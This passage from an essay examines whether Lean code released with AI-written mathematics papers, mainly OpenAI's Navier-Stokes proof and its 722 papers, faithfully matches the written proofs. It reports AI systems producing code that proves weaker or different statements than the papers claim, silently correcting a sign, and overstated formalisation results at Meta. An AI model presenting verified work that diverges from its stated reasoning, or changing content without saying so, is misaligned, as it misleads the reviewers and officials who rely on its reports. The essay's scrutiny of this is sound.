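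This difference may not affect the theorem. The functions in the lemma are smooth, meaning they have derivatives of every order, so a proof can often use one more. The paper's reasoning for four derivatives is also only a few lines long, and a specialist can check it by hand, but Lean has not checked it.

A deeper mismatch occurs at a later step, where the paper limits the effect of pressure using a single measure of the flow. The code's limit also depends on a second measure, and the code proves it by a substantially different argument. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two limits hard to compare, so neither is simply a weaker version of the other.

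Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the researchers noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking. Confirming a discrepancy is much quicker. When the researchers named Lemma 8.6 and asked ChatGPT for discrepancies, it reported the mismatch between the four and the five in under three and a half minutes, and gave the page of the paper and the lines of code where a reader could compare them. That comparison is close to a certificate that the two versions differ, but nothing similar can show that the rest of the paper matches the code.

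### What the code certifies

Lean's acceptance is strong evidence that the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues say the written argument still needs the same peer review as any other proof, though they don't claim it is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper.

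Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy. The company told the press that its models may have found two distinct proofs. This is plausible, and it supports the study's main point, because Lean would then have checked only one of them. OpenAI could add that it described the code as a formalisation of the "results" in its papers, which doesn't promise that the code follows the written reasoning. But Lemma 8.6 is also a result in the paper, and the code proves only a weaker version of it.

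Outside mathematics, a mismatch like this could harm people even when the main conclusion is right. Suppose the road authority's model supplies a machine-checked calculation that the repaired bridge can carry 7.5 tonnes, together with a written explanation for the official. The explanation attributes the bridge's safety to work on the third girder, while the calculation depends on strengthening the second. The official correctly approves the plan. A year later, a maintenance team short of money reads the explanation and postpones the work on the second girder, even though the calculated capacity depends on it.

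### Can software guarantee a faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of automatic translation. Their example is a textbook that takes an equation containing a number *n* and several unknowns, and defines *N* as the smallest *n* for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then defines *r* as 1/(*N* + 1) and says that, obviously, (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

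That identity holds for every number, so the only doubt is whether *r* exists. Suppose the equation is *x* + *y* = *n*. It always has a solution, since *x* can equal *n* and *y* can equal 0, so there is no smallest *n* without a solution, and neither *N* nor *r* exists. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. Code that uses this function sets *N* to 0 and *r* to 1, and Lean accepts the identity for an *r* that the textbook never defined.

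To avoid this, a translator has to know whether *N* exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that when the equation has nine or more unknowns, no program can determine this in every case. Even a program that could solve the halting problem, which is Wentworth's counterexample, would fail. More elaborate definitions make the question harder, without limit. They call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem", by which they mean any problem at a finite level of a particular scale of difficulty.

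The theorem rules out a translator that, for every possible text, either translates it faithfully or correctly declares that it can't be translated, but it leaves open a useful translator that sometimes answers "I don't know". Authors normally show that the objects they define exist. If that proof was missing, a translator could ask for it or write the assumption into the code, so that the identity begins "if *N* exists". Wentworth's critics similarly said that a customer can ask for a program that visibly halts.

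The theorem also doesn't explain the mismatches in the Navier-Stokes proof, because noticing that four is different from five doesn't require solving an impossible problem. The mismatches probably arose because success was judged by whether Lean accepted the code, and Lean doesn't check the paper.

A project at Meta better shows how hard faithful translation is in practice. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. The developers checked whether the translations were faithful mainly by having other AI systems review them. Lean users soon objected. The project's paper claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but a reader named Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Another reader found that in algebraic geometry, the AI seemed to have succeeded only on material already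 in Mathlib. These are comments on individual books, not an audit of all 26, but they describe serious errors that neither Lean nor the AI reviewers had caught.

### The 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, each claiming a new result. Its models had spent an average of three hours per paper, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman.

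Kevin Buzzard writes in his Xena post that "around 45%" of the papers came with Lean code, which would be about 325, but he later refers to 290 theorems with code, or 40%. The second figure is probably better because it looks like a count rather than an estimate. He adds that in about 38 of these cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

| What OpenAI supplied | Papers | Share of all 722 |
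|---|---|---|
| Code that states the main theorem | about 252 | 35% |
| Code that does not state the main theorem | about 38 | 5% |
| No code | about 432 | 60% |

One of the 38 papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself and points out that OpenAI never said the code covered the main result. His impression is that the company published before some of the code was finished. A reader could still be misled, much as they could be by a research agent's citation that leads to a real page on the right topic but doesn't support the claim.

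Buzzard wrote in November that, for many of the papers, nobody had systematically run the checks he recommends for AI-written Lean code. He had no reason to expect failures, but until someone runs those checks, the 252 in the first row are candidates for certification.

OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. The error rate among the papers without code is still unknown, because nobody has checked them all. A Lean version might also have missed the sign error. A faithful translation would have failed at the wrong sign, but an AI might have corrected the sign without saying so, as ChatGPT did with the factorisation, and left the mistake in the paper.

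### A proof under review in private

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. It published the AI's output for two of them but withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof related to another Millennium Prize Problem. That problem asks in part whether Yang-Mills theory, which underpins physicists' understanding of the universe, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI says its model has proved that it does. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it.

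Expert review before publication can save other people from studying a faulty proof, and mathematicians had complained that AI companies were flooding their field with nearly impenetrable papers. But until the committee releases the proof, outsiders have only the company's claim. If the committee approves it, outsiders will also have five expert opinions. As Goldman's example of the copying expert showed, five opinions are stronger evidence than one only to the extent that the members examined the proof independently.

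### Certainty without understanding

Most critics of the Navier-Stokes proof accept that the theorem is true but object that the proof has taught them little. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, though he thinks it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". In September, Maynard and 24 other Fields medalists signed a statement on AI in mathematics that describes solving problems as only a means to "conceptual understanding and insight".

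In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede object to the idea that formal code is the ideal form of a proof. They argue that mathematicians should be able to understand, share and discuss a proof. A reader who understands a proof doesn't have to take anyone's word for the theorem, because in principle she can check every step herself.

They acknowledge that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. The standard explanation of why people can still rely on such proofs is that someone could, in principle, turn them into complete formal proofs. If that is right, it is hard to deny that a formal proof establishes its theorem. The case for intelligible proofs is stronger as an account of what mathematicians want from a proof besides certainty.

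Friedman is between the two sides. He believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and says he doesn't know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He compares mathematics to a dialogue between someone making a claim and a sceptic resisting it. Lean automates the sceptic's resistance, but a person also learns from resisting. For example, someone who doubts that a straight line can cross a circle at most two times can try to picture a third crossing. They will fail, but trying gives them a clearer idea of lines and circles.

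It is fair to accuse someone of appealing to authority if she has only heard that Lean accepted a proof. The accusation is weaker if she runs several independent checkers herself, as the official could with the Riemann proof. The Next Web's argument is therefore right about the theorem, but it doesn't extend to the paper, where mathematicians would look for ideas to use elsewhere.

Unlike a mathematician, the official couldn't follow 166 pages on fluid equations however well they were written, so she would have to take the word of experts who had read them. A machine-checked proof requires her to trust fewer people. She would still benefit if a specialist understood why the vortex forms, because the specialist could advise her on cases the theorem doesn't cover, such as a fluid with no outside force.
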